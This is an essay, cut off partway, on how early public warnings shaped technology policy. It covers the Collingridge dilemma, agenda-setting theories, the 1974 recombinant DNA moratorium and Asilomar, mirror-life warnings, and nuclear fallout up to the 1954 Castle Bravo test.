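# When Public Warnings About a New Technology Change What Happens: Historical Evidence and What It Means for AI

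## What makes a warning early, and how could we tell that it changed anything?

A warning is early if identifiable people publicly claim that a technology may cause serious harm before anyone has established the harm or most people have accepted it. Scientists, doctors and campaigners have given such warnings about recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), nuclear weapons tests, CFCs (chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators), tobacco, the fossil fuels that warm the climate, and social media. Researchers and company heads now warn about artificial intelligence. Laws followed some of the older warnings within a few years, while decades of argument followed others. Scholars of technology and politics have tried to explain the difference, and much of their work concerns timing.

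A new technology can be easiest to change when the evidence that it does harm is weakest. In an invented example, a small company develops a floor varnish that dries in ten minutes. In the first year, one of its chemists finds scarred lungs in four of twelve mice that breathed the fumes. Changing the formula would take a few weeks, but four mice are too little evidence to convince anyone. Fifteen years later, hospital records leave little doubt that the fumes scar human lungs too. By then the varnish is on the floors of thirty million homes, three factories make nothing else, builders plan their week around the short drying time, and a trade association pays lawyers to defend the product.

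### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they have information about those effects and the power to change the technology. This creates a dilemma because the two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. In the early stages, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

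Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars worked and how drivers used them, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see both problems but found change very hard. Collingridge's explanation was that other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them as well. A technology that has become hard to change because of investment, habits, jobs and lobbying is usually called entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political reason. The benefits of an innovation usually arrive at once and go to particular people, who then have something to defend, while the harms come later and are spread thinly across everyone.

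Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In his view, people in the early years cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. His remedy was to preserve the power to change course by making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and can soon be undone. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing the option with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and found those features in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, and the US space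 shuttle. The varnish company could have followed the advice by selling in one town for two years, checking the lungs of the workers there, and keeping its old slow-drying product on the market.

Collingridge admitted that all of this costs money, and Croy's main objection starts there. A company cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and undoing errors. To decide how much to spend, it needs some idea of how frequent and serious the errors will be, a prediction Collingridge had declared impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy concludes that foresight comes in degrees, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

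The objection is a good one, and it clarifies what an early warning is for. The chemist with twelve mice is far from proving that the varnish harms people, but can name an organ to watch, a solvent to suspect, and a commitment, such as the first large factory, that the company would do well to postpone. That is enough to make a reversible course of action cheaper and better targeted.

The dilemma is also more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that it refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control always fails. Control has worked better where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. It has also worked better for dangers that come from research itself rather than from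 a product in wide use, and in systems such as civil aviation, where engineers build in layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations run everything. It has worked less well where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and politicians react to the technology, and where the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability.

Late controls can also achieve a lot. The same article cites estimates that deaths in the United States from coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 under tighter rules, more than a century after the first coal-fired power stations opened. Advocates of control often fail at first, then make progress as the activity grows too large to dismiss as trivial. This delay is tolerable only if the damage stays reversible in the meantime.

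### Stages of development

For most technologies, a scale of four stages is enough to say how early a warning came, though the borders between the stages are rough.

| Stage | Who handles the technology | What a warner can usually point to | What resists change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Researchers and developers | Theory, animal tests, analogies | Careers, grants, scientific ambition |
| First use | A few firms, sites or customers | First accidents, small studies | The money of a few investors |
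| Mass use | A large part of the public | Statistics on whole populations | Sales, convenience, popularity |
| Entrenched use | The public, and industries that depend on the technology | Long records of harm | Jobs, habits, infrastructure, lobbying |

The stage also affects who can give the warning. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki notes that at the start, only the people closest to the development work may know the likely consequences. A laboratory-stage warning will therefore tend to come from insiders, who may have reasons to keep quiet. Once the technology is in mass use, doctors, statisticians and journalists can find the harm for themselves.

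"Early" can mean several things, and arguments about timing often mix them up. A warning can be early in the calendar, many years before the present or before a law. It can be early relative to the evidence, which is the sense used in the definition of an early warning. It can also be early relative to the technology's use, which is the sense that matters for the power half of Collingridge's dilemma. When researchers tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, the warning was very early by the calendar, decades ahead of the strong laws and well ahead of general opinion. But it was late relative to use, because cigarettes were already a mass habit with a rich industry behind it.

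The same confusion can distort comparisons of lag, the number of years between the first credible public warning and the first binding rule. A binding rule is a law, treaty duty or funding condition that carries a penalty, so pledges and calls for study don't count. A five-year lag is short for a chemical that takes thirty years to spread, but long enough for an app that reaches a billion people in that time to go from first use to being entrenched.

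### Five things a warning can change

People who ask whether a warning "worked" may have different results in mind. The first is attention, when newspapers report the warning and the danger comes up in opinion polls and parliamentary questions. The second is research, when funders pay for studies they would not otherwise have funded. The third is a change in voluntary conduct. Scientists may agree to a moratorium (a temporary halt to an activity while they assess its risks), companies may reformulate their products, and customers may buy something else. The fourth is a binding rule. The fifth is a change in the harm itself, such as fewer people with scarred lungs than there would have been without the warning.

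Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. The chemist might appear on every front page but prompt no research, because no agency considers varnish its responsibility. Research might follow but lead only to calls for more research over the next ten years. A ban on the solvent might pass but do little to protect people's lungs, if inspectors never visit building sites or if manufacturers switch to a substitute that turns out to be just as harmful. The results can also arrive out of order. Customers frightened by the news might stop buying the varnish within a month, which would reduce the harm without any rule.

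When we judge whether a warning worked, we therefore have to specify which result we mean. Attention is the easiest to measure, so people may count it as success. The warner cared about harm, but a change in harm is usually the hardest result to trace to anything the warner did.

### The counterfactual question

To tell whether a warning changed anything, we have to ask what would have happened without it. Suppose a chemist publishes an open letter about a solvent used in varnish, and the government bans the solvent two years later. The letter may have caused the ban, but several other explanations fit the order of events equally well. New hospital data may have prompted the chemist and the ministry to act separately. A competitor may have introduced a safe varnish at the same price, after which the industry stopped resisting a ban. The chemist may even have written the letter because a ban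 already looked likely. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes how many participants rush to get involved once major legislation looks likely, so warnings may cluster before a rule because the rule is already on its way. The warnings we remember are also a biased sample, because people retell the ones that came before famous laws and forget the ones that led nowhere.

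We can also give a warning too little credit. If a warning leads people to remove a danger in time, the harm never appears, and the warning can later look like a false alarm. A warning may also bring forward a rule that was coming anyway, and the benefit of that is easy to underestimate. If the varnish injures 2,000 people a year and the letter brings an inevitable ban forward by three years, the letter has spared about 6,000 people.

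Scholars of protest and advocacy have long struggled to tell whether a campaign changed anything. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, found a lot of work on what social movements achieve, but little of it was systematic. In a later chapter, *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, Giugni and Bosi still called linking a movement's activities to later change the main challenge for researchers. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that "foggy chains of causality" in politics make it almost impossible to evaluate a single advocacy project, as opposed to a whole field or organisation. If they are right, we should be much less confident that one letter produced a law than that ten years of research and campaigning did.

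Some evidence is stronger than the fact that a change followed a warning. Researchers can sometimes compare similar countries that heard the same warning at different times or from people of different standing. Officials' papers sometimes record what they planned before and after the warning. A rule sometimes contains a detail, such as a named solvent or an exposure limit, that only the warners had proposed. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, recommend a method that uses such evidence. The evaluator writes down each step by which the advocacy should have led to the policy, looks for evidence of each, and weighs rival explanations. The method cannot show what would have happened without the warning, but it can show that the warning was one cause among several, and sometimes that it was probably not a cause.

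### Three accounts of how issues reach government

To weigh rival explanations, we need some idea of what else moves a government to act. Political scientists have offered three well-known accounts, and each suggests when a warning should have the most effect.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, separates three streams of activity that run side by side: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and the politics of elections, public mood and interest groups. Policy changes significantly only in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that attention moves much faster than proposals do. Attention jumps from one problem to the next, while a workable proposal takes years of drafting, circulation and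 trimming before it is technically sound, affordable and acceptable to enough people. Experienced advocates therefore prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to, though most windows close before anyone has used them.

On Kingdon's account, an early warning is most useful for starting, out of public view, the research and drafting that will be needed when a policy window opens. A warning that arrives at the height of public interest without a remedy should lead to hearings but no rule. It may not even hold attention for long, because officials are more willing to stay focused on a problem they know how to solve.

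The scheme's weakness is its looseness. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications of it between 2000 and 2014, and judge that few stay faithful to Kingdon's concepts. Inferring an open window from the passage of a law explains nothing, so a historian needs separate evidence for each stream. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) raises another difficulty, that policy often doesn't change for years while all three streams keep moving. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained such periods by "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a hearing on it. Where an industry has one, warnings should fail repeatedly, and then change may come fast when the monopoly breaks.

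Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) focuses on sudden events that make officials notice a problem. Kingdon had already written that problems often need "a little push" (quoted in *During Disaster*, 2021), and that crises, powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences can provide it. Birkland narrowed this to the focusing event, which is sudden, relatively rare, harmful or suggestive of worse to come, and known to the public and to officials at about the same time. An explosion at the varnish factory would qualify, but lung scarring that develops slowly over fifteen years would not, because it isn't sudden.

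Warnings about sudden dangers should therefore get the strongest response just after an accident, while the response to warnings about slow, scattered harm should take a long time to come. Warning people before an accident is still useful, because someone has to raise the worry first. In Kingdon's view, a disaster holds attention only if it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

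The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a cycle of five stages. At first, only some experts are alarmed by a bad condition. Then the public discovers it and becomes alarmed, but is very confident that it can be solved quickly. Next, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest declines as they grow discouraged, threatened or bored. Finally, the issue enters a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a minority suffers, a majority or a powerful minority benefits, and the problem is not exciting in itself. Many harms from popular products fit that description closely.

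Downs's cycle implies that warnings work best between the time the public discovers a problem and the time it realises what solving it would require. For an entrenched technology, those requirements are large and easy to publicise. After that, repeating the warning should achieve less each time. However, Downs also observed that agencies and programmes founded during the surge of attention usually outlive it, so a brief period of alarm can have lasting effects if it creates an institution.

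Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested parts of Downs's theory on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the five policy areas where they compared the years before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. That supports Downs on the survival of institutions, but a new agency is not the same as a new policy, and the average hides differences between policy areas. In transportation, their counts work out at about 2.2 changes a year before the peak decade and 1.8 after it.

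In all three accounts, a danger has to get a national government's attention before anything is done about it. That may be unnecessary while a technology is still in the laboratory, because a few hundred researchers who take a warning seriously can change their own conduct within weeks, without a disaster, public alarm or a legislative vote.

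## Did the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA succeed because it came so early?

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. They used restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut can join, even if one comes from a toad and the other from a bacterium. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries alongside its chromosome, and put the plasmid into a living bacterium, which then copies the gene each time it divides.

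Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. Scientists feared that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, settle in people's intestines and cause cancer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists other fears from the time, including new plant diseases, drug-resistant microbes and gut bacteria that could digest cellulose. When the public warning came, nobody had seen any of this happen, and the technique was used only in research. Rules followed within about two years.

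### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. The virus already had a bad reputation because it had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people. That June his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and by the autumn had decided to postpone putting the DNA into bacteria.

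The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that EcoRI could splice DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers, which took about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks and to publish their request. It appeared in *Science* that September.

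The Academy turned to Berg, who by then had a further reason to worry. His private decision to give up a tumour-virus experiment had stopped only the one in his own laboratory. Other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg told Time, in *Doomsday*.

In July 1974, Berg's committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually known as the Berg letter (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also urged care with other animal DNA. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder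 of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signatories said their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

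### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, roughly 60 of them from outside the United States, along with sixteen journalists and a few lawyers. They argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous. The most useful idea was to weaken the bacteria so that any that escaped would die outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led the session on this "biological containment", and a group of virus specialists worked late that night designing a safer carrier.

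On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described what the courts might do to a scientist whose organisms injured someone, and said the secretary of labor might even have the final say over laboratory rules. The talk alarmed the audience, and Fredrickson thinks it made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. When Berg called for a vote the next day, minutes before lunch, only four or five people raised their hands against it.

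The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* ended the moratorium and set out four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
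| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work with the most dangerous genes or organisms that the rules allowed | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants deferred a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They expected the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

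A day after the meeting closed, NIH's new advisory committee on recombinant DNA held its first session and adopted the statement as provisional rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were not law, but scientists who took NIH money had to follow them. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. NIH took action against his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. Because NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, they count as a binding rule. They came just under two years after the Berg letter, a short lag compared with the other cases.

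The link between the warning and the rules is unusually easy to trace. In its letter, Berg's committee had asked for an advisory committee, guidelines and an international meeting, and all three followed. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how British science should respond to the letter. No accident or new hospital data emerged between the warning and the rules that could explain them instead. Some rules might have come anyway, because the National Cancer Institute already had safety guidelines for tumour viruses and NIH had formed a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972. But by then scientists could splice almost any DNA, and the earlier precautions were not written for that.

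### Cities, courts and Congress

The scientists had hoped to keep the matter among themselves, but the publicity spread the alarm. Officials held hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium. It then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, later estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978.

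In February 1977 Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first of that Congress's twelve bills on recombinant DNA. That May an environmental group, Friends of the Earth, sued to stop all recombinant research, and another plaintiff sued to block an experiment that NIH wanted to run to measure the risk. The court in the second case denied the injunction in March 1978. Scientists who had published their worries in 1974 now lobbied against a law, as did their professional societies, and none of the bills passed. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, pressure from scientists steadily cooled legislators' enthusiasm through 1977 and 1978. Berg instead told Grace that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technique could make money.

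New evidence also weakened the case for a law. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli* and judged it very unlikely that anyone could turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. Yet Fredrickson admits that NIH's guidelines clearly needed revision within six months and then stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. NIH had promised to revise them often but had not written down a procedure for doing so, and every proposed change led to a dispute over procedure.

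Revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the precautions for others and set out how to make further changes. The rules were relaxed again in the early 1980s. By about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the job the Asilomar scientists intended for it, according to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. As Downs would have predicted, the committee continued after the alarm had faded, and it was still meeting in 1990.

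### Why the rules took hold

The people who gave the warning led the field. Boyer and Cohen, who had made the technique practical, signed the Berg letter, as did James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Three of the five scientists who organised Asilomar later won Nobel prizes. Young researchers who ignored the warning would have been defying the people most likely to judge their grants and papers.

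The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made voluntary agreement easier than it would be now. But scientists in a small field don't always keep their promises. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, worried about some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, and NIH agreed to share them only with scientists who signed a promise to take precautions. Fredrickson reports that a number of those scientists broke the promise. They belonged to the same scientific community as the people who kept the moratorium a few years later. One plausible difference is that the moratorium was public, so anyone who broke it risked disgrace before the whole profession.

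The request was also modest, covering two classes of experiment and lasting seven months. The committee kept its list short partly so that others would be more likely to accept it.

Even this modest agreement soon needed outside support. By the spring of 1976, Fredrickson writes, the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". This was one reason NIH issued the guidelines without waiting for an environmental impact statement, which could have taken years. Most funding for recombinant research came from the federal government, chiefly from NIH and the National Science Foundation, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its funding.

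The industry hardly existed yet, and although a few companies took part in the early discussions, none had a product to defend. According to Grace, companies later followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, even though the guidelines did not bind them and many people had expected trouble. Grace points to strong incentives and bigger safety budgets. It also helped that scientists at Asilomar knew Congress might act if they did not. Many accepted limits they disliked in order to keep control of their own work.

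Several of these conditions are common in a technology's first years, when it tends to have few practitioners and no rich industry, so fewer people have to agree and they give up less. Two others owed more to luck. The field's leaders happened to be the ones who were worried, and a couple of agencies funded most of the work. If an equally early warning had come from a junior outsider in a field with hundreds of private backers, there is little reason to think the same rules would have followed.

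### The danger that did not appear

Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. They have learned that genes move between species in nature far more often than anyone knew in 1975. Grace concludes that the dangers the conference set out to avert "appear to have been close to non-existent". A warning is a false alarm if people later learn, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist as feared. By that definition, the 1974 warning was a false alarm about accidental epidemics from ordinary laboratory work.

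Watson signed the letter in July 1974, but at Asilomar he called for the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions under discussion. Singer asked what had changed in the six months since. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg then voted against the final statement. Cohen and Boyer have also criticised the process. The author Henry Bourne, drawing on their recollections, suggests that some participants voted for the statement because they were afraid to speak their minds.

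Walters answers that scientists in 1973 or 1975 did not know enough to estimate the harm reliably, while the dangers of working with infectious germs and tumour viruses were well known. Grace adds that it can be sensible to call for caution even if you think disaster is unlikely, provided it would be bad enough. Both points are fair, but the scientists should still have consulted more experts on infection. At Asilomar the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked the members of one panel which of them had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had little experience. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more of these experts, who had a better sense of how hard it would be to make *E. coli* K-12 dangerous. The reassuring judgement reached at Falmouth in 1977 rested partly on old information, so some of it could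 probably have come sooner.

The false alarm did fairly little harm. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. That is still a real loss for a technique that went on to transform biology and medicine. But much of the delay came from 1976 to 1978, when the rules stayed unchanged after evidence for relaxing them had arrived. A fixed review date would have shortened the delay without weakening the original warning.

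The new rules also had a benefit that did not depend on the feared hazard being real. Biochemists with little training in microbiology had been crowding into the field. Some handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. The rules forced them to learn safer habits, and Berg later counted this among the most important results.

If the danger had been real, the rules would probably have helped somewhat, but the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. Grace shows the limit of better procedures with a calculation. Suppose dangerous organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if it can destroy civilisation.

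It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the evidence had looked worse. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, admitted that he would probably have found it easy to rationalise away the same concerns if they had threatened his own work.

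### What the agenda left out

Asilomar was early relative to the use of recombinant DNA, but scientists already had the equipment for the experiments they discussed, and some had experiments on hold. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace was looking for a precedent for work on AI risks expected to be fifteen or more years away, and found that Asilomar was not one in this respect.

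In 1982 Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, made the related complaint that the participants had organised the discussion around experiments they wanted to do themselves, and had ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. That is slightly too harsh, since the *Summary Statement* has a sentence about serious problems that might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. But the organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and they invited few people from outside molecular biology. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decisions, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

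Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They point out that a similar process for stem cells failed because people disagreed about morals, not laboratory risk. They are probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in three and a half days. But the narrow agenda meant that nobody at the meeting was responsible for the questions it left out.

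Weapons were the most serious of these. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and at the close their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Their government had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but was secretly expanding its own weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which ran much of the programme, later described efforts to engineer antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax bacteria. Spreading drug resistance to new bacteria was the first kind of experiment that Berg and colleagues had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. Historians who say that everyone kept the moratorium can only be describing laboratories that outsiders could observe.

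A longer agenda probably would not have changed Soviet policy, since a secret programme that ignored a treaty was unlikely to follow a conference's recommendations. Baltimore has also said that natural germs still make more promising weapons than engineered ones. But he thinks the attention paid to recombinant weapons probably drew concern away from natural ones, which would be a small harm from the warning.

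### Mirror life

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary, and this time they discussed biological weapons. They also discussed mirror life, the subject of a public warning two months earlier. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms, for example, build their DNA from the right-handed form. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

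Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists warned of the dangers in December 2024. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, livestock, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it. Experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years to build one, so this warning comes much earlier relative to the technology than Berg's did.

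In 1992, scientists warned against attempts to make mirror life, but funders in the European Union, the United States and China still supported mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The warning came about as early as a warning can. Mirror life was then a remote prospect, and there was no particular experiment for anyone to postpone.

The 2024 warning has attracted much more notice. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life is growing, and noted that laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that several scientific and regulatory bodies have called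 for tight limits on developing mirror bacteria. Nield also describes a British proposal, not yet tested, to detect mirror organisms from the way light twists as it leaves a sample. No group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, but nobody could build one yet, so this is weak evidence that the warning has restrained anyone.

Binding rules seem to be some way off. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, is still meant to give officials a common understanding of the basic facts. Deciding which research to restrict is also harder than it was in 1974. Mirror versions of single proteins may make useful drugs, because they seem to last longer in the body, and many biologists want to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Progress in both fields brings a mirror cell closer. In late 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues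 Fund, a large international group of experts, warned that such work might accidentally make mirror life possible. Restricting it would require scientists to give up more than they did in 1974, when they paused two kinds of experiment for seven months.

Public funders also have less control than NIH had in 1976. By 1995, according to figures Walters cites, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on medical and health research, compared with $13.4 billion from the federal government. A rule that applied only to public grants would now not cover a large part of the research.

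## Did public alarm about fallout bring about the 1963 test ban?

Unlike the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, the physicists who foresaw a nuclear arms race in 1945 could not publish their fears or stop the work themselves. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and the US Army controlled both their papers and the weapon. Their warning came very early and had almost no effect. Governments acted on a later, narrower warning about the radioactive dust from weapons tests.

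### Warnings before the bomb

In the spring of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard made the first attempt at restraint by urging colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that some journals eventually agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the absence of papers, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously.

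Szilard later joined a committee of seven scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, at the project's Chicago laboratory. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The committee wrote that without a prompt international agreement, the result would be "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

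A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government otherwise. They wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Atomic Archive) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Franck Report was also secret, so it could not rouse anyone outside the government. Even the version released after the war had cuts, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

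In June 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work and punished violators, and no country could have vetoed the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

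The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the committee had been right about the arms race. Following its advice might not have prevented the race, because Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the American project. The scientists could not act on the warning themselves, and the few officials who could were occupied with finishing the war.

### How fallout reaches a child's teeth

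When a nuclear bomb explodes on or near the ground, it sucks up soil, coral or water and mixes it with the radioactive remains of the weapon. The heavy particles fall within hours. The lighter ones drift with the wind, and a hydrogen bomb throws some of them into the stratosphere, where they can circle the earth for months or years before falling, mostly in rain.

This fallout contains strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity and behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. Children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. Because the crown of a tooth doesn't slowly renew itself as bone does, it keeps a permanent record of the strontium in the child's diet while the tooth was forming, as Rosenthal explains in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation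 in Teeth and Bone of Children*.

### Castle Bravo and the first calls to stop

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout landed on inhabited atolls, and the Americans had to evacuate 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel. According to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency history, Bravo was the only American test that caused prompt harm to civilians.

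The US government tried to control what the public learned about the Bravo test. The test still became a focusing event, largely because a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, returned to port on 14 March with its crew sick. Ash from the test had fallen on the 23 men, and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that made and tested the weapons, answered on 31 March. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he said it was "exaggerated and mistaken" to describe the test as "out of control". He also said that the islanders appeared "well and happy" and that radiation in the United States was far below any harmful level. He did not claim that the critics had spoken too soon.

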